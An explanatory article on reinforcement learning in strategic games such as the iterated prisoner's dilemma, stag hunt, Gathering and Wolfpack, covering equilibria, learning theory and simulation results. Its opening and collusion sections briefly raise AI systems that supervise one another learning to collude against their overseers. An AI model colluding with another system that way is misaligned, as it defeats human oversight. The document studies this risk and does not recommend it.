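# Reinforcement learning in strategic games as a way to study AI cooperation

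## Games, learning agents and what counts as cooperation

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a numerical reward, and over many repetitions shifts towards the actions that brought more reward. Researchers also train several agents at once in a shared environment, sometimes in games where individual gain conflicts with joint gain. In these games, agents may learn to cooperate, defect, exploit one another or collude against someone outside the game, and researchers record which of these happens and under what conditions.

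AI safety researchers took up these games because AI systems that each faithfully serve their own user can still come into conflict when those users want different things. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) raises this point against the habit of testing systems in isolation. Researchers also study the games because some proposals for supervising powerful AI use one system to check another, and those proposals may fail if the two systems learn to cooperate against the people who rely on them.

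Whether small games are informative about powerful systems is in dispute. The games themselves are simple.

### The prisoner's dilemma, once and repeatedly

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players simultaneously choose whether to cooperate or defect, without any binding agreement. The table gives the agent's payoff first and its co-player's second. A co-player is the other player in the game, whether partner or rival.

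| | Co-player cooperates | Co-player defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Agent defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the co-player cooperates, the agent gets 3 by cooperating and 5 by defecting. If the co-player defects, the agent gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Defection gives the higher payoff in both cases, and the same is true for the co-player, so two self-interested players get 1 each when they could have had 3. Mutual defection is the game's only Nash equilibrium, the only pair of choices from which neither player can gain by changing its own choice alone. Any payoffs in the same order produce the same dilemma. Researchers usually add the condition that two rounds of mutual cooperation must give each player more than taking turns at exploiting each other (here 6 against 5).

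The table shows two motives for defecting: greed, because defecting against a cooperator gives 5 rather than 3, and fear, because defecting against a defector gives 1 rather than 0. *Multi-Agent, Human-Agent and Beyond* (Mu, Guo and colleagues, 2024) counts a game as a social dilemma if it has either motive and mutual cooperation is the best joint outcome. The paper's stag hunt has only fear. Mutual cooperation gives each player 5, defecting against a cooperator gives 2, mutual defection gives 1 and cooperating alone gives 0. Nobody gains by defecting against a cooperator, and mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both equilibria. Hawk-dove has only greed, because mutual defection is each player's worst outcome. If players don't randomise, it has two equilibria, and in each of them one player defects and the other cooperates.

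In early 1950 Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, of the RAND Corporation, had two colleagues play a game with the prisoner's dilemma's structure a hundred times in a row. The players did not defect in every round, although the equilibrium required it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) recounts John Nash's comments on a draft of the report, in which he distinguished games with a known last round from games that may always continue. Most later work depends on this distinction. If both players know which round is the last, they have no reason to cooperate in it, because no round follows. They then have no reason to cooperate in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. If the game may always continue, there is no last round from which to start this reasoning.

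The usual way to model an open-ended game is a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, the weight that a player gives to the next round's payoff relative to this round's. Mathematically it makes little difference whether γ stands for impatience or for the chance that the game goes on. Let the co-player follow grim trigger, which means cooperating until the first defection and defecting forever after. An agent that always cooperates against it receives

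3 + 3γ + 3γ² + … = 3 / (1 − γ)

An agent that defects at once gets 5 now and 1 in every later round:

5 + γ + γ² + … = 5 + γ / (1 − γ)

Cooperation yields at least as much as defection when 3 ≥ 5(1 − γ) + γ, which simplifies to γ ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5. When this holds, two players following grim trigger are in equilibrium and cooperate in every round. The threat of permanent defection is credible because a player facing it can do no better than defect in return, which makes mutual defection an equilibrium as well.

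### Many equilibria

Mutual cooperation is only one of the patterns that sufficiently patient players can sustain. The general result, known as the folk theorem, is that if players care enough about the future, repeated play has an equilibrium for almost any division of payoffs that the game can produce, as long as each player gets more than the minimum the others could hold it to. In the table above, that minimum is 1 a round.

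The theorem also covers lopsided outcomes, such as one in which both players cooperate in odd rounds and the agent defects on a cooperating co-player in even rounds. The agent then averages 4 per round and the co-player 1.5. If any departure triggers permanent mutual defection, the co-player does best to follow the pattern once γ exceeds roughly 0.84. Permanent mutual defection is also an equilibrium, at every value of γ. Whether players cooperate depends on which equilibrium they reach, so showing that cooperation can be an equilibrium is very weak evidence that they will.

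*On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2016) pooled 157,170 choices by 2,415 human subjects from 15 papers on the repeated prisoner's dilemma. By their seventh repeated game, 14% of subjects cooperated in the opening round where the payoffs and γ ruled out a cooperative equilibrium, compared with 49% where they allowed one. The theory therefore predicts fairly well where cooperation will fail, but about half of the experienced subjects defected even where it could have succeeded.

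Part of the explanation is uncertainty about the co-player. A player who is unsure whether it faces grim trigger or a permanent defector has to weigh the loss from cooperating alone, which the 0.5 threshold does not include. A stricter test requires cooperation to be the better choice when the two kinds of co-player are equally likely. With the payoffs above, this raises the threshold from 0.5 to 0.6. At γ = 0.55, a player would need to put the chance of meeting grim trigger at about 69% for cooperation to be the better choice; at γ = 0.9, a chance of one in seventeen is enough. Dal Bó and Fréchette found 56% cooperation in the same opening round in games that passed the stricter test, and 16% in games that did not. Some games that passed still drew little cooperation.

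These results come from human subjects, who arrive with expectations about one another. A learning algorithm usually starts with none, and the equilibrium it reaches, if any, depends on how it learns.

### How the agents learn

Reinforcement learning formally describes a game as a Markov game, which extends the Markov decision process from one agent to several. *A review of cooperation in multi-agent learning* (Du, Leibo and colleagues, 2023) defines a Markov decision process as a set of states, a set of actions, a rule giving the probability of each next state, a reward for each action in each state, and a discount factor. The agent uses a policy to choose actions based on what it observes, and learning aims to find a policy with the highest expected sum of discounted rewards. In a Markov game, the next state depends on the actions of all the agents together, and each agent has its own reward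 function. Michael Littman brought this framework into reinforcement learning in 1994, according to *A Survey of Multi Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025).

The contents of the state matter a great deal for cooperation. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines a Markov policy as one that picks an action from the current state and the step number alone. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, an agent whose state leaves out the last round's moves cannot reward or punish anybody, however patient it is. Experimenters therefore often use the last pair of moves as the state, so a policy consists of an opening move and a response to each of four states. Several well-known policies can be written this way, and all three in the next table open by cooperating. Tit-for-tat copies the co-player's last move. Pavlov (also known as win-stay, lose-shift) cooperates if both players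 made the same move last round.

| Last round | Tit-for-tat | Pavlov | Grim trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | cooperate | cooperate | cooperate |
| Only the co-player defected | defect | defect | defect |
| Only the agent defected | cooperate | defect | defect |
| Both defected | defect | cooperate | defect |

Algorithms search for policies in two main ways. Q-learning keeps an estimate Q(s, a) for every state s and action a: the discounted reward to expect from taking that action now and acting as well as possible afterwards. When the agent receives reward r and arrives in a new state s′, it revises the estimate:

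Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) ]

The maximum is over the actions a′ available in the new state, and the learning rate α sets how far each new experience moves the old estimate. The agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate but occasionally tries another. For a single agent in a fixed environment with a finite number of states and actions, the estimates converge to the correct values under certain conditions on α.

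Policy-gradient methods adjust the policy directly. The policy π has adjustable parameters θ (in practice the weights of a neural network), and the algorithm moves them in the direction that raises expected reward J:

∇J(θ) = E [ Q(s, a) ∇ log π(a | s) ]

Here ∇ log π(a | s) is the change in the parameters that would make action a more likely in state s, and Q(s, a) weights that change by how much reward the action brings, so actions that led to high reward become more probable. The widely used PPO algorithm belongs to this family.

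Both methods have difficulty when the co-player is also learning. The simplest approach is independent learning, in which each agent maximises its own reward and treats the others as part of the environment. That environment then changes whenever another agent improves its policy, a difficulty known as non-stationarity. For example, a Q-learner with α = 0.1 and γ = 0.9 that has learned the correct values against tit-for-tat estimates the value of cooperating after mutual cooperation as 3/(1 − 0.9) = 30. If the co-player then switches to defecting in every round, the agent cooperates, receives 0, and revises its estimate to 0.9 × 30 + 0.1 × (0 + 0.9 × 30) = 29.7. The second 30 is its value for the following state, which it also learned against tit-for-tat. The true value of cooperating is now 9. Against a co-player with a fixed policy, the estimates would become accurate after enough rounds,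 but a learning co-player may have changed again by then, partly in response to the agent's own slow adjustment.

The literature distinguishes three kinds of game by how the agents' rewards relate. In a common-payoff game, all agents receive the same reward, so there is a clear best outcome and the difficulty is finding it together. In a zero-sum game, the rewards add up to zero, so one side's gain is the other's loss. In a general-sum game, the rewards can add up to anything, so both sides can gain or both can lose. Examples include the prisoner's dilemma, bargaining and trade.

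Two-player zero-sum games were favourable for early successes because a policy that is part of an equilibrium guarantees its player a certain payoff whatever the opponent does. A developer can therefore train an agent by self-play, against copies or earlier versions of itself, and deploy it against unfamiliar opponents with some confidence. *Decentralized Q-Learning in Zero-sum Markov Games* (2021) also proves convergence for agents that adapt independently in this setting. General-sum games have no such payoff guarantee. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2019) notes that every discounted Markov game with finitely many states and actions has at least one equilibrium, but there may be many, and two agents trained separately can learn policies from different ones. Convergence is also harder in general-sum games, and the theory gives only partial answers.

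### Four meanings of cooperation

Researchers use the word "cooperation" for at least four things, and evidence of one can be weak evidence of another.

"Cooperation" most commonly means high joint payoff. Two agents that both cooperate in the game above collect 6 between them each round, the highest total in the table. Joint payoff is easy to measure, and it may be the only practical measure in larger simulated worlds, because no single action there is labelled "cooperate". But it doesn't show why the agents behaved as they did. An agent that cooperates unconditionally earns 3 a round with another such agent and 0 against a defector.

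An agent with a reciprocal policy decides whether to cooperate based on how its co-player behaves. Two tit-for-tat players produce the same record as two unconditional cooperators, with each player scoring 3 in every round. To tell the two pairs apart, an experimenter has to introduce a defection and see whether the other agent responds. Du and colleagues call for agents that will meet strangers to cooperate reciprocally with like-minded partners and to be robust against those who try to exploit them.

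Cooperation may also come from concern for others that the designer builds into the reward. Suppose each agent's reward is its own payoff plus w times its co-player's. Against a cooperator, cooperating brings 3 + 3w and defecting brings 5, so cooperating is better if w exceeds 2/3. Against a defector, cooperating brings 5w and defecting brings 1 + w, so cooperating is better if w exceeds 1/4. With w above 2/3, cooperating is therefore better whatever the other agent does, and the agents no longer face a dilemma. Mu and colleagues survey work that has increased cooperation by building fairness and social preferences into rewards. This approach is feasible for a developer who controls every agent. Hammond and colleagues doubt that it will help much where self-interested parties develop their agents independently, since nobody can then set everyone's reward. An agent with such a reward can also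 be exploited by one without it. At w = 1, for example, it would keep cooperating with a permanent defector.

Collusion is cooperation among some agents at the expense of people or firms outside the arrangement. The same payoff table describes two sellers if "cooperate" means "keep the price high" and "defect" means "undercut". The sellers then get their 3 each at their customers' expense, and the threat in grim trigger keeps the price high. The agents' policies could be the same as in a case of cooperation that everyone would applaud. The difference is that the customers are worse off, and the payoff table leaves them out. Classic definitions of collusion also require secrecy, and often communication, but it is hard to attribute an intention to collude to a simple pricing algorithm that has merely learned that high prices are profitable.

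### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

The same distinctions apply to failures. Hammond and colleagues classify failures in groups of AI agents by whether the agents' objectives are identical, mixed or opposed, and by whether people want the agents to cooperate.

Miscoordination occurs when agents fail despite sharing an objective. For example, driving on either side of the road works if everyone picks the same side, but a mixture can cause collisions. To illustrate this, Hammond and colleagues fine-tuned two copies of GPT-3.5, a language model that was already old at the time. They trained one on American rules for making way for emergency vehicles and the other on Indian rules, which call for pulling over to the opposite side. The pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulated scenes, compared with 2 of 40 for models without the fine-tuning.

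Conflict, in their usage, is any outcome among agents with mixed objectives that could be improved for one agent without making another worse off. Wars and lawsuits qualify, and so do an overfished lake and mutual defection in the prisoner's dilemma, where both players could raise their payoffs from 1 to 3. Most of the experiments on social dilemmas study conflict in this sense.

Collusion is the reverse case, in which agents cooperate but people would rather they did not. Markets are the standard example. Collusion also includes agents that share a single objective their overseers would reject, and the worry about AI systems supervising one another belongs here.

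Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to become rarer as AI improves, because agents will communicate better and have better models of each other. They think more capable agents may make conflict and collusion worse, because both arise from a gap between the agents' goals and what people want from them. This forecast is based on the structure of the games. The driving experiment, which paired two cooperative but badly matched models, does not test it.

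## What theory says about where learning agents end up

The definition of an equilibrium doesn't explain how players would find one. Theorists have found strong reasons to doubt that players who keep adjusting their behaviour will eventually reach a Nash equilibrium in games in general, although this is a common defence of the concept. The results they can guarantee are weaker. In the prisoner's dilemma, learners that meet the best-known of these guarantees end up defecting against each other. Simple learners can still come to cooperate, but for Q-learning this has been proved only under narrow conditions.

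### No learning rule is known to reach equilibrium in every game

Problems arise in games whose equilibrium requires players to randomise. A mixed strategy assigns a probability to each action. Suppose two players each choose heads or tails. The agent wants to match, and the co-player wants to differ and gets 1 for doing so. In equilibrium the agent plays heads half the time, because at any other frequency the co-player could gain by favouring one side. If the co-player's payoff for playing tails against heads rises to 3, the agent's equilibrium strategy changes even though its own payoffs do not. When the agent plays heads with probability p, the co-player now expects 3p from tails and 1 − p from heads, and these are equal at p = 1/4.

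This is a problem for a learner that sees only its own rewards. The economists Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell call a learning process uncoupled if no player's updates depend on the other players' payoffs. Independent Q-learning and policy-gradient methods are both uncoupled. In 2003 Hart and Mas-Colell constructed a game whose only equilibrium is mixed and can't be reached by any uncoupled process of a certain kind. Toonsi and Shamma explain why this result is plausible in *Higher-Order Uncoupled Learning Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium* (2026). At such an equilibrium a player does equally well with every action, so it has no reason to choose the exact probabilities that leave its opponents indifferent. It also can't calculate those probabilities, because it doesn't know its opponents' payoffs.

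The theorem covers learners whose only internal state is their current strategy. Later researchers gave each player an extra variable to forecast changes in its payoffs. Players who responded to the forecast reached the equilibrium of the game Hart and Mas-Colell had used, while remaining uncoupled.

This workaround is only partial. *Higher-Order Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium* (Toonsi and Shamma, 2023) studies gradient play, in which each player shifts its strategy towards the actions that currently pay more, and allows any number of extra variables. It shows that for every game with an isolated equilibrium in which all players mix over all their actions, some version of gradient play converges to that equilibrium from nearby starting points. But for every version, there is a game with a single equilibrium of this kind that it fails to reach, and a rescaled copy of Hart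 and Mas-Colell's game is enough to show this. The later paper by Toonsi and Shamma constructs pairs of games such that any learner that settles on the mixed equilibrium of one can't settle on that of the other.

Learning can fail to reach equilibrium even when players see each other's payoffs. *Nash, Conley, and Computation* (Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2022) considers every continuous rule that takes players' current mixed strategies to their next ones without using chance or memory of earlier play. It applies these rules to a variant of rock-paper-scissors whose equilibria form a closed loop of six segments in a four-dimensional space of strategies. A continuous process that drew every starting point into the loop and kept it there would have to turn a solid space into a loop with a hole in the middle, which topology forbids. Under any such rule, some starting points must therefore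 lead players to cycle, to settle somewhere that is not an equilibrium, or to leave an equilibrium.

Milionis and colleagues found games in which no such rule converges even to approximate equilibria, meaning strategies from which nobody could gain more than about 0.09 by switching when payoffs are scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The result still holds if the payoffs change slightly, so these games are not isolated cases. The theorem doesn't cover rules that involve chance, and some of those do reach approximate equilibria almost surely. It therefore doesn't apply to Q-learning with random exploration, but that doesn't guarantee that Q-learning converges.

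Two of the same researchers have since argued that the real obstacle is computation. Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2026), in *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria*, point out that the theorem for exact equilibria needs both a game with unusual numerical coincidences and a demanding definition of convergence. In almost all games a convergent rule exists, and it is trivial: pick one equilibrium and move straight towards it. But to follow this rule the players must first compute an equilibrium, and computer scientists believe that no efficient algorithm can do this for every game. (Formally, an efficient algorithm would imply P = PPAD, where PPAD is the class of problems that reduce to finding a Nash equilibrium.)

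Biggar and colleagues conjecture that the same holds for every convergent rule, meaning that if its steps could be computed efficiently in every game, P would equal PPAD. This doesn't follow directly from the difficulty of finding equilibria, because a rule with efficient steps might need exponentially many of them. They prove the conjecture for the straight-line rule. A single step of that rule reveals a line on which the equilibrium lies, and they show that finding an equilibrium on a given line is easy, so an efficient version of the rule would make it easy to find equilibria in general. They also rule out, under a related assumption that most complexity theorists accept, any efficient rule that comes with an efficiently computable measure of its progress towards equilibrium. The general conjecture remains open. Biggar and colleagues consider it very plausible, mainly because researchers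 have searched for an efficient convergent rule for seven decades without success, but they also show that the usual style of proof is unlikely to settle it.

These results matter little for a prisoner's dilemma played once, because learners that respond to their immediate payoffs easily reach mutual defection, the only equilibrium. The limits apply to richer games, where a developer can't assume that long training will bring agents to any kind of equilibrium.

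### What no-regret learning guarantees

Learners can reach a weaker goal in every game. Hartline (2026), in *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms*, defines a learner's regret by comparing what it earned with what the best single action would have earned over the same n rounds:

Regret = (1/n) [ max Σ u(a, i) − Σ u(aᵢ, i) ]

Here u(a, i) is the payoff action a would have brought in round i, aᵢ is the action the learner took, each sum runs over all rounds, and the maximum is over the possible actions a. A no-regret algorithm drives regret to zero as n grows, whatever the payoffs. It has to randomise, because an adversary that could predict its next action could set that action's payoff to 0 and every other payoff to 1, which would keep regret at 1/2 or more.

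A standard example is exponential weights, which keeps a running total of what each action would have earned so far and chooses actions with probabilities that grow exponentially with those totals. With k actions and payoffs between 0 and h, its expected regret per round is at most 2h√(ln k / n) after n rounds. In a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, this bound is about 0.083 after 10,000 rounds.

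If every player uses a no-regret algorithm, the overall record of play approaches the set of coarse correlated equilibria. A coarse correlated equilibrium is a probability distribution over combinations of actions under which no player would gain by committing in advance to one fixed action while the others played as before. Every Nash equilibrium is one, and so are many distributions in which the players' actions are correlated. The guarantee applies to averages over all rounds. Milionis and colleagues note that play from one round to the next can still cycle or even be chaotic.

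In the prisoner's dilemma, the only coarse correlated equilibrium is mutual defection. With the co-player's moves held fixed, an agent that cooperated in a given round would have earned 2 more by defecting if the co-player cooperated, and 1 more if the co-player defected. An agent that cooperates in a fraction f of the rounds therefore has a regret of at least f. By the bound above, an exponential-weights learner will on average cooperate in no more than about 8% of 10,000 rounds, and this share shrinks towards zero as the game goes on.

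This reasoning treats the co-player's moves as fixed, which is its weak point. Against a tit-for-tat player, an agent that always cooperates earns 3 a round but has a regret of 2 a round, because the co-player cooperated every time and defecting against those moves would have earned 5. An agent that always defects earns 5 in the first round and 1 in every later round, yet it has zero regret, because defection was the best reply to each move the co-player made. By this measure, the defecting agent did better, even though it earned less in every round after the first.

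The calculation leaves out retaliation. A tit-for-tat player would have stopped cooperating with a defector. Hartline describes the classical model as stateless, meaning that an action affects only the current round's payoff. That assumption is reasonable for a small trader in a large market but false for two players who remember each other's moves.

No-regret learning is compatible with cooperation in some games. In the stag hunt, where an agent facing a cooperator gets 5 for cooperating and 2 for defecting, two agents that always cooperate have no regret. Two agents that always defect also have no regret, so the no-regret guarantee doesn't determine which outcome they reach.

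A stricter standard is to have no swap regret, meaning that the learner could not have done better by replacing one action with another every time it used the first. Learners that meet this standard approach a smaller set of outcomes, the correlated equilibria, but in the prisoner's dilemma this set again contains only mutual defection. The stricter standard matters more when a co-player knows which algorithm the learner uses. Hartline reports that such a co-player can manipulate some ordinary no-regret learners and gain more than it could by committing to a fixed strategy and letting the learner respond. It cannot gain this advantage against learners without swap regret.

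### Q-learning with one round of memory

Earlier theoretical work mostly analysed Q-learning agents with no memory of the last round. No cooperative policy can be stable for these agents. At best, the values of cooperating and defecting become equal, which produces some cooperation but no retaliation. In *Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Bertrand, Duque and colleagues (2025) proved that agents with one round of memory can move from permanent defection to stable cooperation. They were motivated by simulations in which pricing algorithms learned to keep prices high, and they count any policy other than always-defect as collusive.

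The two agents in the proof share a table of values, and each reads the last pair of moves from its own side. A table is a fixed point if its policy, played against a copy of itself, would earn exactly the values in the table. Further learning then leaves the table unchanged on average. Only always-defect, grim trigger and Pavlov can be fixed points in which both agents behave alike.

Tit-for-tat is missing from this list, although it is the best-known reciprocal policy, because it prescribes different moves in two states where the same move is best. In both states, the co-player plays tit-for-tat and is about to cooperate. In the first, both players cooperated last round. In the second, only the co-player defected, and it will now copy the agent's cooperation. The agent's choice has the same consequences in both states, because later play depends only on the players' current moves. With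 payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, cooperating leads to 3 in every round, and defecting leads to 5, 0, 5, 0 and so on, as the players take turns retaliating. Cooperating is therefore better in both states if γ is above 2/3, and defecting is better in both if γ is below 2/3. Tit-for-tat cooperates in the first state and defects in the second, so at least one of its moves must be a mistake, except when γ is exactly 2/3 and the choice makes no difference.

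The other three policies do not have this problem. Two Pavlov players, for example, make the same move as each other whatever happened last round. Bertrand and colleagues also note that all three are subgame perfect equilibria, which means their prescribed moves remain best replies after every history, even those the policies would never produce. For Pavlov, this depends on the payoffs and on γ.

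### When Pavlov is stable

Write T for the temptation payoff from defecting against a cooperator, R for the reward from mutual cooperation and P for the payoff from mutual defection. Suppose that two Pavlov players have just cooperated. If the agent cooperates again, it gets R in this round and R in the next. If it defects once, it gets T now. The players' moves then differ, so both defect in the next round and the agent gets P. After that round their moves match again, both return to cooperation, and from then on the agent earns the same as if it had never defected. Cooperating is therefore better when

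R + γR > T + γP

which rearranges to

γ > (T − R) / (R − P)

The numerator is the gain from one defection, and the denominator is the loss from the single round of punishment that follows. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the threshold is (5 − 3)/(3 − 1) = 1. Since γ is below 1, Pavlov is not an equilibrium in this game, however patient the agents are. At γ = 0.9, for example, cooperating brings 3 + 2.7 = 5.7 over the two rounds and defecting brings 5 + 0.9 = 5.9. Grim trigger is still an equilibrium when γ is 0.5 or more, because its punishment never ends.

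Bertrand and colleagues used a game with a weaker incentive to defect. They set all four payoffs with one number, g, between 1 and 2. Mutual cooperation gives each player 2g, defecting against a cooperator gives 2 + g, mutual defection gives each player 2, and cooperating alone gives g. Their main experiments used g = 1.8.

| | 5/3/1/0 game | Game with g = 1.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Defect against a cooperator (T) | 5 | 3.8 |
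| Both cooperate (R) | 3 | 3.6 |
| Both defect (P) | 1 | 2 |
| Cooperate against a defector | 0 | 1.8 |
| Gain from one defection (T − R) | 2 | 0.2 |
| Cost of one round of punishment (R − P) | 2 | 1.6 |
| γ must exceed | 1 | 0.125 |

They set γ to 0.6, far above the threshold of 0.125. At that γ, Pavlov is stable only if g is above about 1.45. In the appendix, they varied g between 1.75 and 1.9, so in all of these tests an agent that defects gains little and loses a lot. Within this range, the agents reached cooperation faster as g increased.

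### From mutual defection to Pavlov

The agents begin by defecting in every state. They then learn lose-shift, a policy that cooperates after mutual defection and defects in every other state. Lose-shift is not a fixed point, so the agents move on from it and reach Pavlov.

A worked example shows the mechanism. Take g = 1.8, γ = 0.6 and a learning rate of 0.1, as in the paper's experiments, and leave out exploration. In this game permanent mutual defection is worth 2/(1 − 0.6) = 5, and permanent mutual cooperation is worth 3.6/(1 − 0.6) = 9. Suppose that the table starts with these values, which satisfy the theorem's conditions:

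| Last round | Value of cooperating | Value of defecting |
|---|---|---|
| Both defected | 6 | 7 |
| Both cooperated | 8 | 8.5 |

Defecting has the higher value in both rows, so both agents defect. Each time they do, they receive 2, and the value of defecting after mutual defection falls from 7 towards its true level of 5. After 17 rounds it drops just below 6, the untested value of cooperating in the same state, and the agents switch to lose-shift.

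In round 18 both agents cooperate and receive 3.6. In round 19 both defect, because the table still gives defection the higher value after mutual cooperation. As they alternate, the value of defecting after mutual cooperation falls from 8.5, because defecting brings them back to a payoff of 2. By the end of round 21 it is 7.99, below the 8 for cooperating, so the policy is now Pavlov. Both agents cooperate from round 22 onwards, and the value of cooperating after mutual cooperation rises from 8 towards 9.

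Bertrand and colleagues show that the length of each phase grows in proportion to 1/α, where α is the learning rate, so halving a small learning rate roughly doubles the time agents take to reach cooperation.

In this example the two agents share a table, start in the same state and never explore, so they make the same move in every round. They never receive the 3.8 for defecting against a cooperator or the 1.8 for cooperating with a defector. They choose together between 3.6 each and 2 each, which is not a dilemma. The same steps would lead to Pavlov in the 5/3/1/0 game, where it is not an equilibrium, because agents that never deviate alone would never find out that doing so would raise their payoff. Bertrand and colleagues assume throughout that γ is above the Pavlov threshold, but the threshold only matters once the agents explore.

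### Optimism, exploration and the shared table

The path depends on certain starting values being too high. With the payoffs above, the value of cooperating after mutual defection must start between 5 and 6.5. If it starts below 5, the value of defecting never falls far enough for the agents to try cooperation. The value of cooperating after mutual cooperation must start between 6.5 and 9. Defecting in that state is worth 6.5 to agents that alternate, so with a lower starting value for cooperating they would keep alternating and never reach Pavlov. When Bertrand and colleagues ran the algorithm with starting values that broke one of their conditions, the agents did not reach Pavlov.

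A programmer can set these starting values directly in a table, but not in a neural network, where they come from random weights. Bertrand and colleagues therefore suggest training the agent first against a co-player that moves at random, cooperating half the time. Against this co-player, defecting earns 2.9 a round on average and cooperating earns 2.7. The agent learns to defect in every state, but its values are above 7, well over the 5 that permanent mutual defection is worth. When it then plays against a copy of itself, it earns less than those values predict. In five runs of this procedure with a small neural network, exploration fell from 50% to 1% during self-play, and the agents reached Pavlov after about 6,000 iterations.

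The second theorem covers agents that explore, meaning that they sometimes take the action with the lower value, which can lead one agent to defect alone. If exploration and the learning rate are both small enough, the agents reach a cooperative policy with a probability arbitrarily close to 1. The theorem counts both Pavlov and lose-shift as cooperative, so its guarantee is slightly weaker than that of the version without exploration. In simulations with 100 runs of 2,000 rounds for each setting, cooperation was more frequent when both parameters were small. Agents that explored 20% of the time did not learn to cooperate. Frequent exploration weakens the incentive to cooperate, because a co-player that often deviates by accident neither rewards nor punishes reliably.

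The most restrictive condition is that both agents share one table of value estimates. When the estimates come to favour cooperation after mutual defection, both agents switch in the same round, and each receives 3.6 on the first attempt. With separate tables, one agent would usually switch first. It would cooperate alone and receive 1.8, less than the 2 it was already getting, so its high estimate of cooperation would start to fall before the other agent had tried cooperating. A shared table is realistic for copies of one system that train together, but not for competing firms, whose pricing algorithms motivated the work.

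Bertrand and colleagues call self-play the major limitation of their analysis, since both proofs depend on it. They cite simulations by Barfuss and Meylahn (2023) in which two Q-learners with separate tables still cooperated most of the time. Those agents kept switching between policies, of which Pavlov was the most common. This suggests that the result doesn't depend entirely on the shared table, but there is no proof for separate learners with memory. The theorem also doesn't extend to policy-gradient methods, which have often learned to defect in simulated dilemmas.

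## Independent learners in simulated social dilemmas

Researchers can predict little from the theory about what learning agents will do in most social dilemmas, so they run simulations. In the simplest design, every agent is an independent learner that maximises its own reward.

In *Multiagent reinforcement learning in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Sandholm and Crites (1996) had Q-learning agents play against tit-for-tat and against each other. All of the agents learned the best policy against tit-for-tat, but they had more trouble with other learners, whose behaviour kept changing and who had no built-in tendency to cooperate. Agents did best when they saw more past moves, stored their estimates in a table rather than a neural network, and explored for longer.

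### Gathering and Wolfpack

Cooperating in the prisoner's dilemma takes a single move, but in most real conflicts an agent also has to learn how to cooperate or defect effectively. Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) studied this problem at DeepMind in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*. A sequential social dilemma is a Markov game in which cooperation and defection are whole policies, and the payoffs from those policies form a social dilemma.

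The two games take place on a grid, in episodes of 1,000 steps. Each agent sees the area around and ahead of it and has eight actions, including moving, turning and firing a beam. It learns with a deep Q-network, a neural network that replaces the table of action values used in Q-learning.

In Gathering, two agents collect apples for a reward of 1 each, and every apple regrows after a set delay. Agents can also fire a beam, and an agent hit twice is removed from the game for a set time. Hitting a rival brings no reward, so the only reason to do it is to have the apples to oneself. Leibo and colleagues therefore measured defection by how often agents used the beam.

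In Wolfpack, two wolves chase a prey. When either wolf touches it, every wolf within a set radius receives a reward, which is larger if both wolves are within that radius. Hunting alone counts as defection. The agents found two ways to cooperate. Either they met first and then hunted together, or one found the prey and waited for the other.

To compare these games with the prisoner's dilemma, Leibo and colleagues reduced each to an empirical payoff table. For Gathering, they trained some agents where apples were plentiful and players were removed only briefly, which produced peaceful policies. They trained others where apples were scarce and removals lasted longer, which produced aggressive policies. They treated the peaceful policies as "cooperate" and the aggressive ones as "defect", played them against each other in every combination, and averaged the rewards.

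Suppose, with invented numbers, that two peaceful agents collect 30 apples each and two aggressive agents collect 15 each. When an aggressive agent meets a peaceful one, the aggressive agent collects 40 and the peaceful one collects 5. Defecting, which here means being aggressive, gains an agent 10 apples against a cooperator (greed) and 10 against a defector (fear), so these payoffs form a prisoner's dilemma.

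Most of the social dilemmas found in Gathering were of this type. Two aggressive agents take turns removing each other, so each gets some time alone with the apples, while a peaceful agent facing an aggressive one never does. Wolfpack produced prisoner's dilemmas, stag hunts and hawk-dove games, depending on the settings.

The reduction requires a somewhat arbitrary line between cooperation and defection, because aggression is a matter of degree. It also leaves out how hard each policy is to learn, which turned out to matter.

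As expected, agents trained for 40 million steps in Gathering used the beam more when apples regrew slowly. They also used it more when a hit removed the rival for longer. When apples were very plentiful, one agent couldn't pick them as fast as they regrew, so it gained nothing by removing the other. In Wolfpack, which had no equivalent of scarcity, the wolves hunted together more when the group reward or the capture radius was larger.

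In *Understanding Agent Cooperation*, Leibo, Lanctot and colleagues (2017) report that larger neural networks made agents more aggressive in Gathering, at every level of scarcity, but less likely to hunt alone in Wolfpack. They propose that larger networks can learn harder policies. Defection is harder in Gathering because the agent has to aim at a moving rival, whereas it can pick apples while almost ignoring the other agent. In Wolfpack, cooperation is harder because the wolves have to coordinate.

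A payoff table can't predict this difference, since both games can produce a prisoner's dilemma. If the explanation is right, greater capability helps whichever behaviour is harder to carry out, so there is no general reason to expect it to favour cooperation. But the evidence comes from only two sizes of small network, and Leibo and colleagues did not test the explanation on a third game.

They also found that more patient agents, those with a higher discount factor, defected more in both games. In repeated games, patience supports cooperation only through the threat of retaliation, and these agents had no record of earlier steps on which to base retaliation. In Gathering, attacking a rival takes time now but brings more apples later, so it appeals more to patient agents.

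### Why some studies find cooperation and others defection

The learning algorithm explains part of the disagreement. Morri, Abusitta and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation*, trained pairs of PPO agents on an iterated prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0. The pairs settled into permanent mutual defection, with a joint payoff of 2 per round. They also reached only 4 of a possible 8 in a stag hunt, even though mutual cooperation is an equilibrium in that game. Q-learners, by contrast, can provably reach the cooperative policy Pavlov under the narrow conditions described earlier.

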